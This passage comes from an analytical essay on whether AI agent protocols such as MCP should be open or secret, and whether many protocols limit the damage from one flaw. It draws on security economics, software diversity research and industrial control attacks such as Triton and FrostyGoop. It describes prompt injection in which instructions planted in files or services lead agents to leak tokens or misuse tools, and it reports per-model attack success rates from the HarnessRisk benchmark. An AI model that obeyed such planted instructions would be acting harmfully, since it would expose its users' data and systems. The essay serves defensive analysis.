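Anderson finds that the fully open and fully closed cases both come to 1,000 hours. A vendor of closed software hopes for the 5,000 hours, since its own staff can read the code and attackers can't. Anderson replies that outsiders do most of the testing of a large product. If λ is 100, 30,000 outside testers are still worth 300 insiders, far more than the dozens a vendor might employ.

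The reply is weaker if a product is small and has few outside testers, or if the vendor can buy a lot of internal testing cheaply, which AI now makes possible.

Anderson defines open and closed systems by how difficult it is to find and fix a flaw, so the argument can apply to specifications as well as source code. But λ is probably smaller for a specification, because a specification reveals mistakes in an interface's design but not the programming errors in each product that implements it.

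### What breaks the symmetry

The two effects cancel only if there are enough bugs for averages to be reliable, the bugs are independent and of the same kind, testers find them at random, and someone fixes each bug as soon as a tester finds it. Anderson expected most real systems to depart from these assumptions, and he presented the result as a way to find out which departures matter.

One factor is who looks for the flaws. Evaluators paid by the vendor often find far fewer than people who want to break the product. In the early 1990s, for example, after the broadcaster Sky encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*, German students who could no longer watch it legally put a lot of effort into breaking the encryption.

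A weak system can look strong if it attracts little interest. Banks used special processors to protect cash machine PINs for about 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry paid attention to them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and Anderson judged that the technology had become largely ineffective. Similarly, a private agent interface may have no reported flaws only because nobody capable has examined it.

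Openness doesn't guarantee close scrutiny either. Volunteers mostly fix what annoys them, so they are unlikely to study a dull component as closely as a hostile government might. Anderson also gives an extreme example of attackers' structural advantage, in which a system has a million bugs and each takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs to find only one, which takes about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours finds about 1,000 bugs, but the chance that these include the attacker's bug is 0.1%.

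The speed of fixes matters too. Anderson cites a study which found that IBM fixed a mainframe bug, on average, the eighth time someone reported it. Customers also put off installing fixes that might disrupt critical systems. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, access to source code can give attackers a temporary lead, because they may easily see from the code whether the attack would work. With a closed program, they need to run a lot of experiments to find out.

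A vendor may also have little reason to fix security flaws. Markets with strong network effects reward companies for shipping early. Some vendors keep quiet about flaws because a fix would contradict their earlier promises. Anderson's team once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the company spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame.

When a product has many suppliers, each tries to pass liability to the others, and obscure designs also make that easier. Anderson's example is the smartcard, whose chip, operating system and applications may all come from different firms. Similarly, an agent often combines a model, a host program and several servers from different companies. If one of the interfaces between them is secret, the other companies will find it harder to show where a failure began.

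Some departures favour openness from the start. Programmers may write more carefully when they expect strangers to read their code, which lowers K. Other departures favour secrecy, at least in the short run. If a vendor gives outside testers the source code, the testers find more bugs at once, and the vendor's staff have to fix them all.

### When disclosure helps defenders

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, starts from two slogans that can't both be right everywhere: "there is no security through obscurity" and "loose lips sink ships". Peter Swire, a law professor, separates how much a disclosure helps attackers from how much it helps defenders. This gives four cases:

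| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps defenders a lot | Open source: disclose | Information sharing: weigh the two effects |
| Helps defenders little | Public domain: disclosure changes little | Military: keep secret |

Secrecy works best against a first attack. A hidden trap may catch the first soldiers who approach a base, but it is less useful if the enemy can keep sending people, watch what happens and pass on what they learn. Attackers can easily probe firewalls, mass-market software and encryption algorithms many times and share their findings, so secrecy protects these systems less.

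Dave Aitel (2004), a security specialist, objected on a mailing list that an attacker who has a copy of a program can run it as often as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't always possible, for example when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker has only occasional access.

Both points apply to agents. Anyone can subscribe to a commercial agent and practise prompt injections on their own account before trying one on a victim, so hiding the interface adds little protection. A company's internal agent is harder to practise on. An outsider might send it a malicious email but never see how it responded, and repeated attempts might alert the company.

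Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders more when a system has many independent users, when there is no way to inform only the friendly ones, and when nobody can order them all to install a fix. These conditions fit MCP's public servers well. A vendor that runs both the agent and its tools can fix them itself, so publishing the details would help its defence less. A proprietary interface may therefore be safer because one firm can update it everywhere, and the firm could still do so if it published the specification.

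### What comparisons of open and closed software found

The available comparisons concern ordinary software, not agent interfaces. *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) examined published flaws in 17 widely used programs, eight open source and nine closed. Schryen chose programs with similar functions and took the flaws from the US government's National Vulnerability Database as of January 2009. The table gives the average number of days between published flaws, so a higher number means that flaws were published less often.

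| Type of program | Closed source | Open source |
|---|---|---|
| Web browser | Internet Explorer 7: 13.3 | Firefox 2: 5.2 |
| Email | Outlook Express 6: 120.7 | Thunderbird 1: 13.8 |
| Web server | IIS 5: 40.9 | Apache 2: 40.6 |
| Office software | Microsoft Office 2003: 19.2 | OpenOffice 2: 63.2 |
| Operating system | Windows 2000: 9.4; Windows XP: 9.0; Mac OS X: 4.6 | Red Hat: 5.5; Debian: 6.5 |
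| Database | Oracle 10g: 29.8; DB2: 136.4 | MySQL: 46.0; PostgreSQL: 59.0 |

Neither open nor closed source software does consistently better. Flaws appeared more often in the open source browser and email program than in their closed source counterparts, but less often in the open source office software. The two web servers were almost identical. Schryen concluded that open and closed source software did not differ significantly in how flaws became public or in how vendors patched them. Schryen and Rich (2010) found that patching depended on the particular developers' policy, and that the severity of flaws depended on the type of program.

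This fits Anderson's argument, but 17 programs are too few to rule out a sizeable difference. The number of published flaws also depends on a program's size and on how many people look for them. Schryen warns against using these figures to rank programs by security.

The pattern over time fits Anderson's model less well. K/t implies that discoveries become rarer if testers work at a constant pace. But an earlier paper, *Security of Open Source and Closed Source Software* (Schryen, 2009), found that in 14 of 17 programs, published flaws accumulated at a steady rate or a series of steady rates. Either people searched harder over time, or their discoveries hardly reduced the number of flaws left.

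*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) examined whether code gets safer with age in OpenBSD, an open source operating system with a strong reputation for security. The study covered 7.5 years and fifteen versions, and traced each reported flaw to the version that introduced it. At the end of that period, 61% of the lines of code dated from before it began and had never changed. That old code contained 62% of the reported flaws.

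One study found strong statistical evidence that OpenBSD had become more secure with age, though slowly. According to Schryen's summary, half of the flaws in the original code had survived for at least 2.6 years. This counts against the popular claim that enough readers will quickly find every bug.

A later study, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues), extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. Both programs had become more secure, but their developers weren't necessarily writing safer code. Another study of open source software, which Dana (2024) quotes in an online discussion, found no evidence that developers were introducing significantly fewer flaws. The improvement therefore seems to come from repairing old code, a process that each new interface has to start from the beginning.

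Ozment and Schechter's method needs a full history of the source code. Outsiders can't repeat it on a closed product, so they have no comparable way to check a vendor's claim that its old code has become safer.

Sam Ransbotham of Boston College studied attacks and found that flaws in open source software carried a higher risk of exploitation than flaws in closed software. According to LinuxInsider, attacks on open source flaws also spread sooner and reached more targets. Schryen counted flaws and patches, not attacks, so the two results could both be true if openness has little effect on how many flaws become public but helps attackers exploit each one before users install the fix.

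Whether a design is open is separate from how much people reveal about a particular flaw in it. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure by a flaw's finder led to earlier and more widespread attacks than disclosure to a limited group. An open interface can therefore benefit from a private channel for reporting flaws, with publication after the fix.

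### How AI changes the costs for both sides

Nearly all of this evidence predates AI systems that can search code for flaws. AI also makes it easier to recover source code from a finished program, which is known as decompilation. 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (2026) that by October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games, work that had taken teams of volunteers years. The task suits AI agents because they can automatically check the rebuilt code against the original game, as TechSpot explains in *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026).

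In Anderson's model, decompilation lowers λ, which cancels out only if it stays the same after testing. In the worked example, an attacker would need 1,000 hours to break into a program whose testers never saw the source code, but only 200 once they can rebuild the code. Testers would need another 8,000 hours with the code to raise that to 1,000 again. If the original testers had the code, the attacker's time falls from 5,000 hours to 1,000, so the vendor loses its advantage but is no worse off than with open code.

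This applies only to programs that an attacker can obtain. Researchers have long reconstructed secret industrial and radio protocols by hand, and AI should make similar work on agent software easier. A host program that customers install on their own computers can be studied this way, and customers can usually see its messages too. Software that runs only on the vendor's servers is much harder to reconstruct, so secrecy will probably last longer for hosted agents than for installed ones.

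AI also speeds up the search for flaws. If attackers and defenders both become ten times faster, the effects cancel for the same reason that λ does. But the model also requires someone to fix each flaw as soon as a defender finds it, and that isn't happening. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers.

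Only about 4% of the 5,083 flaws were marked as fixed. The long-run share is probably higher, because some reports were recent and the ledger may not yet have included every fix. Even so, the gap between flaws found and flaws fixed is large enough to affect Anderson's conclusion. Finding a flaw makes a system safer only once someone fixes it. If maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, making flaws easier to find does little for them but still helps attackers. This is a better argument for secrecy than the old claim that attackers can read open code, because it explains why defenders wouldn't benefit equally.

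The risk from flaws that defenders have found but not fixed depends on whether attackers find them too. Schryen describes a disagreement about how likely this is. Eric Rescorla, in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, thought rediscovery very unlikely and argued against disclosing flaws. Andy Ozment found evidence in OpenBSD that different people tend to find the same flaws, and favoured disclosure. Rediscovery seems more likely now if attackers and defenders use the same few AI models, which would make the backlog of unfixed flaws more dangerous.

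Fixing flaws may also become faster. apenwarr (2026), in *Web Summit Vancouver 2026*, expects that human review of AI-written fixes will soon be the bottleneck, and that AI will help with the review too. Open projects can accept such fixes from anyone, while users of a closed product must wait for its vendor. But publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw was. If most users are slow to install it, they may temporarily be in more danger than before the fix.

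### Cal.com's decision to close its code

On 14 April 2026 Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, announced that it was closing its source code after five years. *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* (Pumfleet, 2026) gives security as the only reason. It argues that finding flaws used to take a skilled person a lot of time, but now anyone can use an AI to search public code for them systematically. Pumfleet compares open source to "giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". The company released a separate version, Cal.diy, under a permissive licence for hobbyists.

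Critics replied that this was security through obscurity. FOSS Force (2026) argued that the approach had worked badly in the past and would not work at all against AI. A reader commented on the article that AI decompilation would soon make all software open source in practice. That argument is less convincing for Cal.com, whose main product runs on its own servers. Attackers may have copies of the code the company had already published, but these will become less useful as the product changes.

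It's FOSS pointed out that Cal.com treated AI only as a tool for attackers, when defenders can use it too. It also noted, and Pumfleet's announcement confirms, that the software Cal.com ran already differed considerably from the public code, including in how it handled logins and data. Attackers therefore could not see the whole system even before Cal.com closed the code, so closing it protects the company less than the announcement implies.

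Pumfleet cited an AI's discovery of a 27-year-old flaw in "the BSD kernel". According to It's FOSS, the flaw was in OpenBSD and the developers have since fixed it. It must have been there for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, so the example shows that human reviewers can miss a flaw in open code for decades. The fix also shows AI helping defenders.

According to the blog WhyOps, the firm Gecko Security used AI to find serious flaws in Cal.com's hosted service in January 2026, including one that let an attacker take over accounts. Cal.com's fear of AI finding flaws in its product was reasonable, but the episode also shows that outside researchers can help by finding them.

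In Anderson's terms, Cal.com is trying to reach the 5,000-hour case, in which its own testers have the code and attackers don't. This is more realistic than it was in 2002, because AI lets a small company buy a lot of testing without relying on volunteers. But the company still has to do the testing and fix the flaws it finds. Pumfleet complains that each AI security product finds different flaws, which suggests that no single product is enough. Anderson made the same point about human testers, who often find bugs in software that seemed reliable to the previous tester.

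Commercial motives for closing code are hard to rule out, because doing so makes a product harder for competitors to copy. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, a follow-up to Swire's model, treats the wish to win customers as a separate reason for secrecy. A security motive would be easier to believe if a company that closed its code also paid independent reviewers to examine it and published how quickly it fixed what they found.

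## Whether many different protocols limit the damage from one flaw

Even if every specification were public, using many protocols could keep one flaw from harming a whole industry but also give each company more to defend.

### One company's attack surface and an industry's shared exposure

In *An Attack Surface Metric*, Manadhata and Wing (2011) turned the idea of an attack surface into something engineers can measure. They describe an attacker as connecting to a system through its channels, calling its methods (the functions that outsiders can reach), and sending or receiving data.

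1. List the entry and exit points, which are the methods through which data enters or leaves the system. Then list the channels and the stored data that an attacker could use. Nothing else counts.
2. Estimate how much damage an attacker could do with each item, and how much effort it would take to reach it. For a method, the damage depends on the privileges it runs with, and the effort depends on the access rights a caller needs.
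3. Divide the damage by the effort.
4. Add up the results for methods, channels and data.

Suppose an MCP server has a search tool that anyone can call and a deletion tool that only administrators can call. Each tool adds its damage score divided by its effort score to the server's attack surface. If the search tool scores 2 for damage and 1 for effort, it adds 2. The deletion tool might score 10 for damage and 5 for effort, so it also adds 2. Restricting a tool to approved callers raises the effort, which shrinks the attack surface whatever the protocol.

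A company that adopts a second protocol and keeps the first adds new methods and channels, so its attack surface grows. But an industry's shared exposure depends on how many companies the same flaw would reach, and the attack surface metric covers only one system at a time. *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity* (Rich, 2010) describes a trade-off in which diversity lowers the risk of one catastrophic failure "by increasing the attack surface and potential points of failure".

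### Ten protocols instead of one

Suppose 1,000 sites use one protocol, which has a 10% chance each year of a serious flaw that exposes them all. Alternatively, ten independent protocols could each serve 100 sites and have the same 10% chance of a flaw. The last column of the table shows the case where each of the ten gets less scrutiny, which doubles its chance of a flaw to 20%.

| | One protocol | Ten protocols | Ten protocols, less scrutiny |
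|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flaw in each protocol | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Expected number of sites exposed | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Chance of at least one flaw somewhere | 10% | 65% | 89% |
| Chance that at least half the sites are exposed | 10% | 0.16% | 3.3% |
| Chance that all the sites are exposed | 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 million |

The split doesn't change the expected number of exposed sites, but it almost rules out a year in which every site is exposed. The chance of at least one flaw rises to 65%, because the chance that all ten protocols avoid one is only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. A site that uses a single protocol still faces a 10% risk, but a firm that must run all ten, perhaps because its customers are spread across them, faces a 65% risk.

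The doubling in the last column is an assumption, and Anderson's model of testing suggests that a split need not raise expected exposure. If ten protocols share the same testers, each gets a tenth of the testing, and attackers find ten times as many of its flaws per hour of work. But the attackers also have to divide their hours among ten protocols. Exposure rises only if the split hurts defenders more than attackers. This is plausible, because reviewers have to learn ten designs to protect everyone, while an attacker can profit from learning one.

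Even if exposure doubles, a split may be worthwhile when a disaster that hits everyone is much worse than several small ones. Sites that are still working can cover for those that aren't, and specialists who repair systems can only be in one place at a time. Suppose, for example, that harm grows with the square of the number of sites exposed in a year. The average harm is then 100,000 units with one protocol, 19,000 with ten, and 56,000 with ten that get less scrutiny. Ten protocols do less harm on average than one until the chance of a flaw in each reaches about 28%. If harm instead grows in proportion to the number of sites, any increase in that chance makes the split worse than a single protocol.

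### The case against software monocultures

The best-known argument for variety in software concerns Microsoft Windows, which made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that this dominance made those computers vulnerable to the same attacks at the same time. Worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next, spread quickly because the next machine was very likely to run the same software. Spare computers protect a company if one breaks down, but not against a worm that can infect the spares too. Geer and colleagues therefore proposed that no operating system should have more than half of the installed base in government or in any critical industry.

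Geer, the lead author, still held this view in a later essay, *A Rubicon*. He argues there that redundancy can increase the risk from deliberate attackers because it copies the flaw. Protection requires mechanisms that don't fail in the same way.

The 2003 report objected to one company's code running on nearly every computer, not to shared protocols. It recommended that Microsoft publish the specifications of its main interfaces and develop future ones with other companies, much as engineers develop internet standards. It blamed undocumented interfaces for locking customers into Windows. It also argued that programmers give more attention to security when their software has to deal with outsiders than when it is written "to speak only to friends". The trade association that published the report had long campaigned against Microsoft's dominance, though it says the specialists reached their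 conclusions independently.

The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 shows why it matters whether a flaw is in a protocol or in the code that implements it. Heartbleed was a coding error in OpenSSL, a widely used program for encrypting web traffic. Other programs that used the same encryption protocol didn't contain the error, so their users were safe without switching protocols.

Bruce Schneier, who helped write the 2003 report, later found several weaknesses in its argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he points out that computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, networks and defences. The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1%. Variety also requires money and expertise, and experts looking after one system may protect it better than less skilled staff can protect two. Soon after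 the report came out, RedMonk's *Monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) had similarly noted that a company that adds a second system has to watch for flaws in both.

Schneier's remaining objection is that a network is roughly as secure as its weakest part, so a few different systems may give attackers more ways in without limiting the damage much. The firm that must run all ten protocols is in this position. He also accepts that some uniformity is unavoidable, because computers need common protocols to communicate. He recommends different implementations of the same protocol, although they can't protect against every flaw.

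These objections weaken the case for making each company use several systems. They are less of a problem for variety across an industry, where each company could use one system and different companies could choose different ones.

### Variety helps against some attacks and not others

In October 2007 a workshop considered a plan by the US Air Force to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. The report, Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, was written with Ken Birman, and both worked at Cornell University. It separates three kinds of attack:

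| Attack | What it exploits | Effect of uniform systems | Effect of varied systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Unsafe settings | Safer, since experts can carefully prepare one set of settings | Riskier, since somebody will probably set up a machine badly |
| Technology | Programming or design errors | Riskier, since one attack works everywhere | Safer, since an attack may work on only some machines |
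| Trust | Machines that trust each other too much | No special protection | Riskier, since attackers can enter through the weakest machine and move on |

The workshop recommended going ahead with the uniform system because its participants believed that configuration attacks were the most common. They were guessing, as they had no data on how often each kind of attack occurred. They expected attackers to turn to programming errors once the settings were safe.

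To prepare for this, they wanted software that automatically varies its own internal details, for example by storing data at different memory addresses on each machine. An attack that relies on a particular address then usually crashes the program instead of taking control of it. Birman and Schneider (2009) again concluded in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* that combining a uniform system with automatic variation is a sensible defence.

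Automatic variation would do little against prompt injection, because planted instructions reach the model through the normal working of the interface and don't depend on memory addresses. Schneider notes that such variation can't stop attacks that exploit what an interface is designed to do, and that any successful standard is a kind of monoculture.

Agents are also unusually exposed to trust attacks. An agent might be logged in to ten services over ten different protocols, but a single model reads the responses from all of them. Instructions planted in the least protected service can lead the model to misuse a tool on the most protected one. The ten protocols give attackers more places to plant instructions, and they don't isolate this agent's services from each other.

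### How often separate designs share mistakes

The ten-protocol example assumes that a flaw in one protocol makes a flaw in another no more likely. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of a similar assumption. At the time, engineers hoped to make critical software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. A computer would run all the versions and use the majority result, an approach called N-version programming.

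Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

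The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in about 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 expected if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

The published counts also show how much a second program can help. The figures below are per million cases, averaged over all the programs or all possible pairs of them.

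| Event | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| One program fails | 702 |
| Both programs in a pair fail | 13 |
| Both would fail if failures were independent | 0.4 |

Variety therefore helped a great deal. Cases that defeated both programs were about 54 times rarer than cases that defeated a single program, though they would have been nearly 2,000 times rarer if the programs had failed independently.

The shared mistakes came from difficult parts of the problem. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, but rounding makes this fail in borderline cases. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused these errors. They avoided generalising from one problem and fairly short programs, and later defended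 the work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The designers of ten agent protocols would also face the same difficult problems, such as deciding who may call a tool and what to do with untrusted text. The 54-fold improvement probably overstates the protection against deliberate attacks, because attackers don't choose their inputs at random. Once they find one of the rare inputs that defeats eight programs, they can use it every time.

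Studies of operating systems are more encouraging. In *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance* (2013), Garcia, Bessani and colleagues examined flaws reported in 11 operating systems over 18 years and found that several combinations of systems shared few flaws. They also took the 1986 results as evidence that variety helps even when failures aren't independent.

However, Garcia and colleagues had in mind a critical service that runs on four machines that check each other's answers, so that it still works correctly if an attacker controls one of them. If all four have the same operating system, one unknown flaw can let an attacker into all of them. If they have different ones, the attacker needs a second flaw before someone repairs the first. A company with ten agent protocols, by contrast, normally uses each for a different set of tools. No other protocol checks the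 result, so an attacker who breaks one can misuse its tools immediately.

Products with different names can also share components. Gorbenko, Romanovsky and colleagues studied six server operating systems, three of them based on Linux, in *From Analysing Operating System Vulnerabilities to Designing Multiversion Intrusion-Tolerant Architectures* (2019). On average, about 40% of the flaws reported in those three were in the Linux kernel, the core they all build on. Ten agent protocols could similarly depend on the same software for logging in or reading messages.

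### Whether MCP is a monoculture

In August 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argued that MCP has become a monoculture. The Alliance produces its research notes with help from AI and without formal review, so the claim needs other evidence. MCP's download figures provide some, because a flaw in such widely used libraries could affect many products. But "MCP" covers several layers, and a second protocol would limit the damage from flaws in only some of them.

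| Where the flaw is | What it could affect | Would a second protocol help? |
|---|---|---|
| The protocol's rules | Every product that follows them | Yes, if its designers avoid the same mistake |
| A shared library | Every product that includes it | Yes, but so would another library for MCP |
| One host program or server | The users of that product | Only if they also change the product |
| The model | Every agent that uses it | No, if the new protocol connects to the same model |

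Like any widely used standard, MCP is a monoculture in its rules. It is less of one in its code, because it has libraries in several programming languages and many companies write their own host programs and servers. Schneier's point about the Storm worm also applies to MCP. Two companies with the same MCP library may give their agents different tools and access rights, so an attack that empties one company's database may get nothing from the other. Nobody appears to have measured how much these differences reduce the damage.

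### Three host programs with the same weak point

An experiment in *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how far weaknesses extend beyond a single product. It tested three separately developed host programs, OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes. The researchers wrote 128 tasks in which an agent doing legitimate work comes across an attacker's instructions in a file, message or other untrusted material. They ran each task three times in a sandbox for each of 14 combinations of model and host program.

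The tasks cover six phases of an agent's work: setting up the host program, adding extensions, routine operation, storing information, taking important actions, and recovering from an attack. In one setup task, the user asks the agent to configure a search index and summarise three policy topics. The supplied configuration file contains instructions to store a password-like token in plain text and share the index with the whole workspace. A safe agent writes the summary but protects the token and limits who can access the index.

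Setup tasks had the highest average attack success rate in all three host programs. Bai and colleagues suggest that this is because the user has already authorised changes to the settings, and the attacker only needs to alter one of them. The result doesn't prove that the three programs share a design mistake, because all three faced the same 22 setup tasks, and the attacks in those tasks may have been more effective than the attacks in other tasks.

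Attack success also varied with the model. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the attack succeeded for the four models tested in every host program. The averages are calculated from these figures.

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 37.3 | 65.4 | 52.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 12.6 | 23.8 | 30.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9 | 55.2 | 65.6 | 67.2 |
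| MiniMax M3 | 31.2 | 26.8 | 14.8 | 24.3 |
| Average | 55.2 | 33.0 | 42.4 | 43.5 |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest rate in every host program, though DeepSeek's was almost as high in Hermes, so its weakness persisted across products. But GLM-5.2 was more than four times as vulnerable in OpenClaw as in Nanobot, so the software around a model can also make a large difference. Average rates ranged from 24% to 67% across models and from 33% to 55% across host programs, which suggests that the choice of model mattered more in this experiment.

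The comparison between host programs isn't controlled, because they differ in their instructions to the model, their tools and how they store information. OpenClaw also ran on its lowest thinking setting, which may have made its models easier to fool. An AI judge scored the runs and agreed with automatic checks of attack success about 90% of the time. Most importantly, the experiment compared host programs, not protocols, so it provides only indirect evidence about whether a second protocol would limit the damage from a flaw.

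The result of the ten-protocol example changes if all 1,000 sites use the same model. Suppose each protocol has a 5% yearly chance of a serious flaw, and there is also a 5% chance that attackers find a reliable way to misuse the model. With a single protocol, the chance that every site is exposed is just under 10%. With ten protocols, it is still about 5%, compared with 1 in 10 billion in the original example, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the model.

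If half the sites used a second model with unrelated weaknesses, the chance of both models failing in the same year would be only 0.25%. But their weaknesses may be related, since developers train models on much of the same text and in similar ways, and even the safest of the 14 combinations let 12.6% of attacks succeed. Knight and Leveson's result is a reason to test new attacks on several models before relying on their differences.

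### Variety behind one protocol

Several implementations of one open protocol could provide some of the benefit of variety without making every tool maker support ten formats. They would limit the reach of coding errors but not of mistakes in the specification. The main obstacle used to be the cost of writing the same software repeatedly. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made this much cheaper and that people have begun experimenting with many versions of one program. But if the same model writes every version, they will probably share more mistakes than the programs by 27 students did.

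The setup attacks in *HarnessRisk* most resemble the workshop's configuration attacks, and uniformity helps against those. A company could give all its agents one carefully checked set of permissions and prevent the agents from changing it. Ten protocols would need ten such sets, and their maintainers would have to get every one right.

Fast repair is another way to limit the damage. In Lawfare's *Heartbleed as Metaphor*, Geer suggests making recovery so quick that users might not notice a failure, and prefers open source code because outsiders can learn from its flaws. A shared library helps because its maintainers can write one fix for every product that includes it. But although the fix for Heartbleed was a small code change, the flaw was still hard to remove because so many separate systems had to install the fix.

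## What the record of industrial protocols shows

Factories, refineries and power grids have used both published and secret protocols for decades, long enough for attackers and researchers to test many of them. These protocols carry commands to controllers, small computers that open valves, start pumps and switch circuits. For example, an engineer's workstation might tell a controller to keep a boiler at 70°C, and the controller then reads a temperature sensor and adjusts the fuel supply. Like these commands, an agent's tool call is a short structured message that can have an effect outside the program that sent it.

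### Why many controllers obey any sender

Modbus is one of the oldest and most common industrial protocols. A Modbus request contains the address of the receiving device, a code for the operation (such as reading or writing), and the memory location and value concerned. It has no field for the sender's name or password, so a controller carries out any correctly formed command it receives, whoever sent it.

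Leaving out passwords and encryption was reasonable when engineers designed Modbus, which Axios' *A malware strain is threatening critical services* (2024) dates to the 1970s. Controllers were on their own cables inside a plant, so anyone who could send a command had already passed the plant's physical security. The controllers had little computing power to spare for encryption, and a forgotten password could have kept an operator from shutting down a boiler in an emergency. Companies later connected these networks to office computers and sometimes to the internet, but they kept the old controllers, which can stay in service for decades.

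Specialists call such products insecure by design because their intended functions lack basic protection. The consultancy Digital Bond coined the term during Project Basecamp, its 2012 study of controllers. An attacker doesn't need to find a programming error. The trade news site Industrial Cyber quotes Ron Fabela of the security company SynSaber as saying that sending the correct command or reading the manual is often enough.

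Whether a protocol has protection is a separate question from whether its specification is public, so there are four combinations:

| | No reliable check on who sends a command | Protection built in |
|---|---|---|
| **Published specification** | Modbus: attack on heating in Lviv, 2024. DNP3: faulty products, 2013 | OPC UA: most internet-facing servers badly configured, 2020 |
| **Secret specification** | TriStation: Triton malware, 2017. Engineering protocols from ten vendors: 56 flaws, 2022 | Siemens controllers: one key for a whole product family, 2022. TETRA radio: weak cipher, 2023 |

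The table includes only cases where something went wrong, so it can't show how often each kind of protocol fails. It is more useful for comparing how protocols fail and what it takes to repair them.

### An attack through a published protocol

In January 2024, attackers sent Modbus commands to heating controllers at a municipal energy company in Lviv, Ukraine. The controllers then took false measurements and malfunctioned. Dragos, an industrial security company, reports that the utility supplied more than 600 apartment buildings and that repairs took almost two days, in sub-zero temperatures.

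The scale of the attack is uncertain. Ukraine's security service told The Record that it affected more than 600 households, not buildings, and that the company quickly restored the heating (*FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter*). Dragos got its information from a branch of the same service, so somebody may have confused households with buildings. The difference is large because an apartment building can contain dozens of households.

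In April 2024 Dragos found malware that sends Modbus commands and named it FrostyGoop. One of its configuration files contained the address of a controller of the make used in Lviv. Dragos' *How to Protect Against FrostyGoop* therefore concludes that the attackers "likely" used it there, through a connection open to the internet. According to The Record, researchers knew of no earlier malware that had used Modbus to disrupt physical equipment.

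The Modbus specification had been public for decades by then. A published and unprotected protocol evidently doesn't lead to constant sabotage, probably because few people want to break heating systems and many controllers are hard to reach from outside. Keeping the specification secret might have delayed the Lviv attackers, but blocking the connection from the internet would have been a better defence.

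Nobody knows how many other devices are exposed in this way. SecurityWeek's *FrostyGoop ICS Malware Left Ukrainian City’s Residents Without Heating* reports about 46,000 internet-facing devices that use Modbus, while Comparitech's *Critical Infrastructure at Risk* counts 179 exposed industrial devices. These figures can't be measures of the same thing. The larger one may cover any machine that responds to Modbus, including researchers' decoys.

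DNP3, a protocol that many electricity companies use, shows another limit of openness. In 2013 two engineers, Adam Crain and Chris Sistrunk, sent malformed messages to DNP3 products from various vendors. Many of the products crashed or stopped responding, and the US government issued several advisories. The faults were mostly in the vendors' code, not in the specification, so publishing the standard had not ensured that vendors implemented it properly. But because the products shared a published format, Crain and Sistrunk could test them all with the same software. With secret protocols, they would first have had to work out each vendor's format.

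### How attackers learned a secret protocol

The best-known attack on a secret industrial protocol took place at the Petro Rabigh refinery in Saudi Arabia. The refinery used Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers, which shut down equipment when conditions become dangerous. Engineers program these controllers through a protocol called TriStation. An analysis by samvartaka (2018) describes TriStation as undocumented and without authentication, although owners could have restricted which machines the controllers accepted commands from.

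Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), written for the US Department of Energy, gives the following timeline:

1. By May 2017 the attackers had entered the company's office network through a badly configured firewall.
2. Around 29 May they used stolen administrator credentials to reach an engineering workstation.
3. On 2 June they accidentally shut down one safety controller, which stopped the refinery for about a week. Engineers blamed a mechanical fault.
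4. On 4 August their malware, known as Triton, caused six safety controllers to begin a shutdown. The refinery stopped for ten days and lost about $938,000 in revenue.
5. Outsiders did not fully understand the attack until November, when Dragos published its analysis.

The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a research institute controlled by the Russian government. According to the FBI, bugs in the malware triggered the August shutdown, and the resulting investigation exposed the attackers. If they had succeeded, they could have disabled the refinery's safety system during a real emergency.

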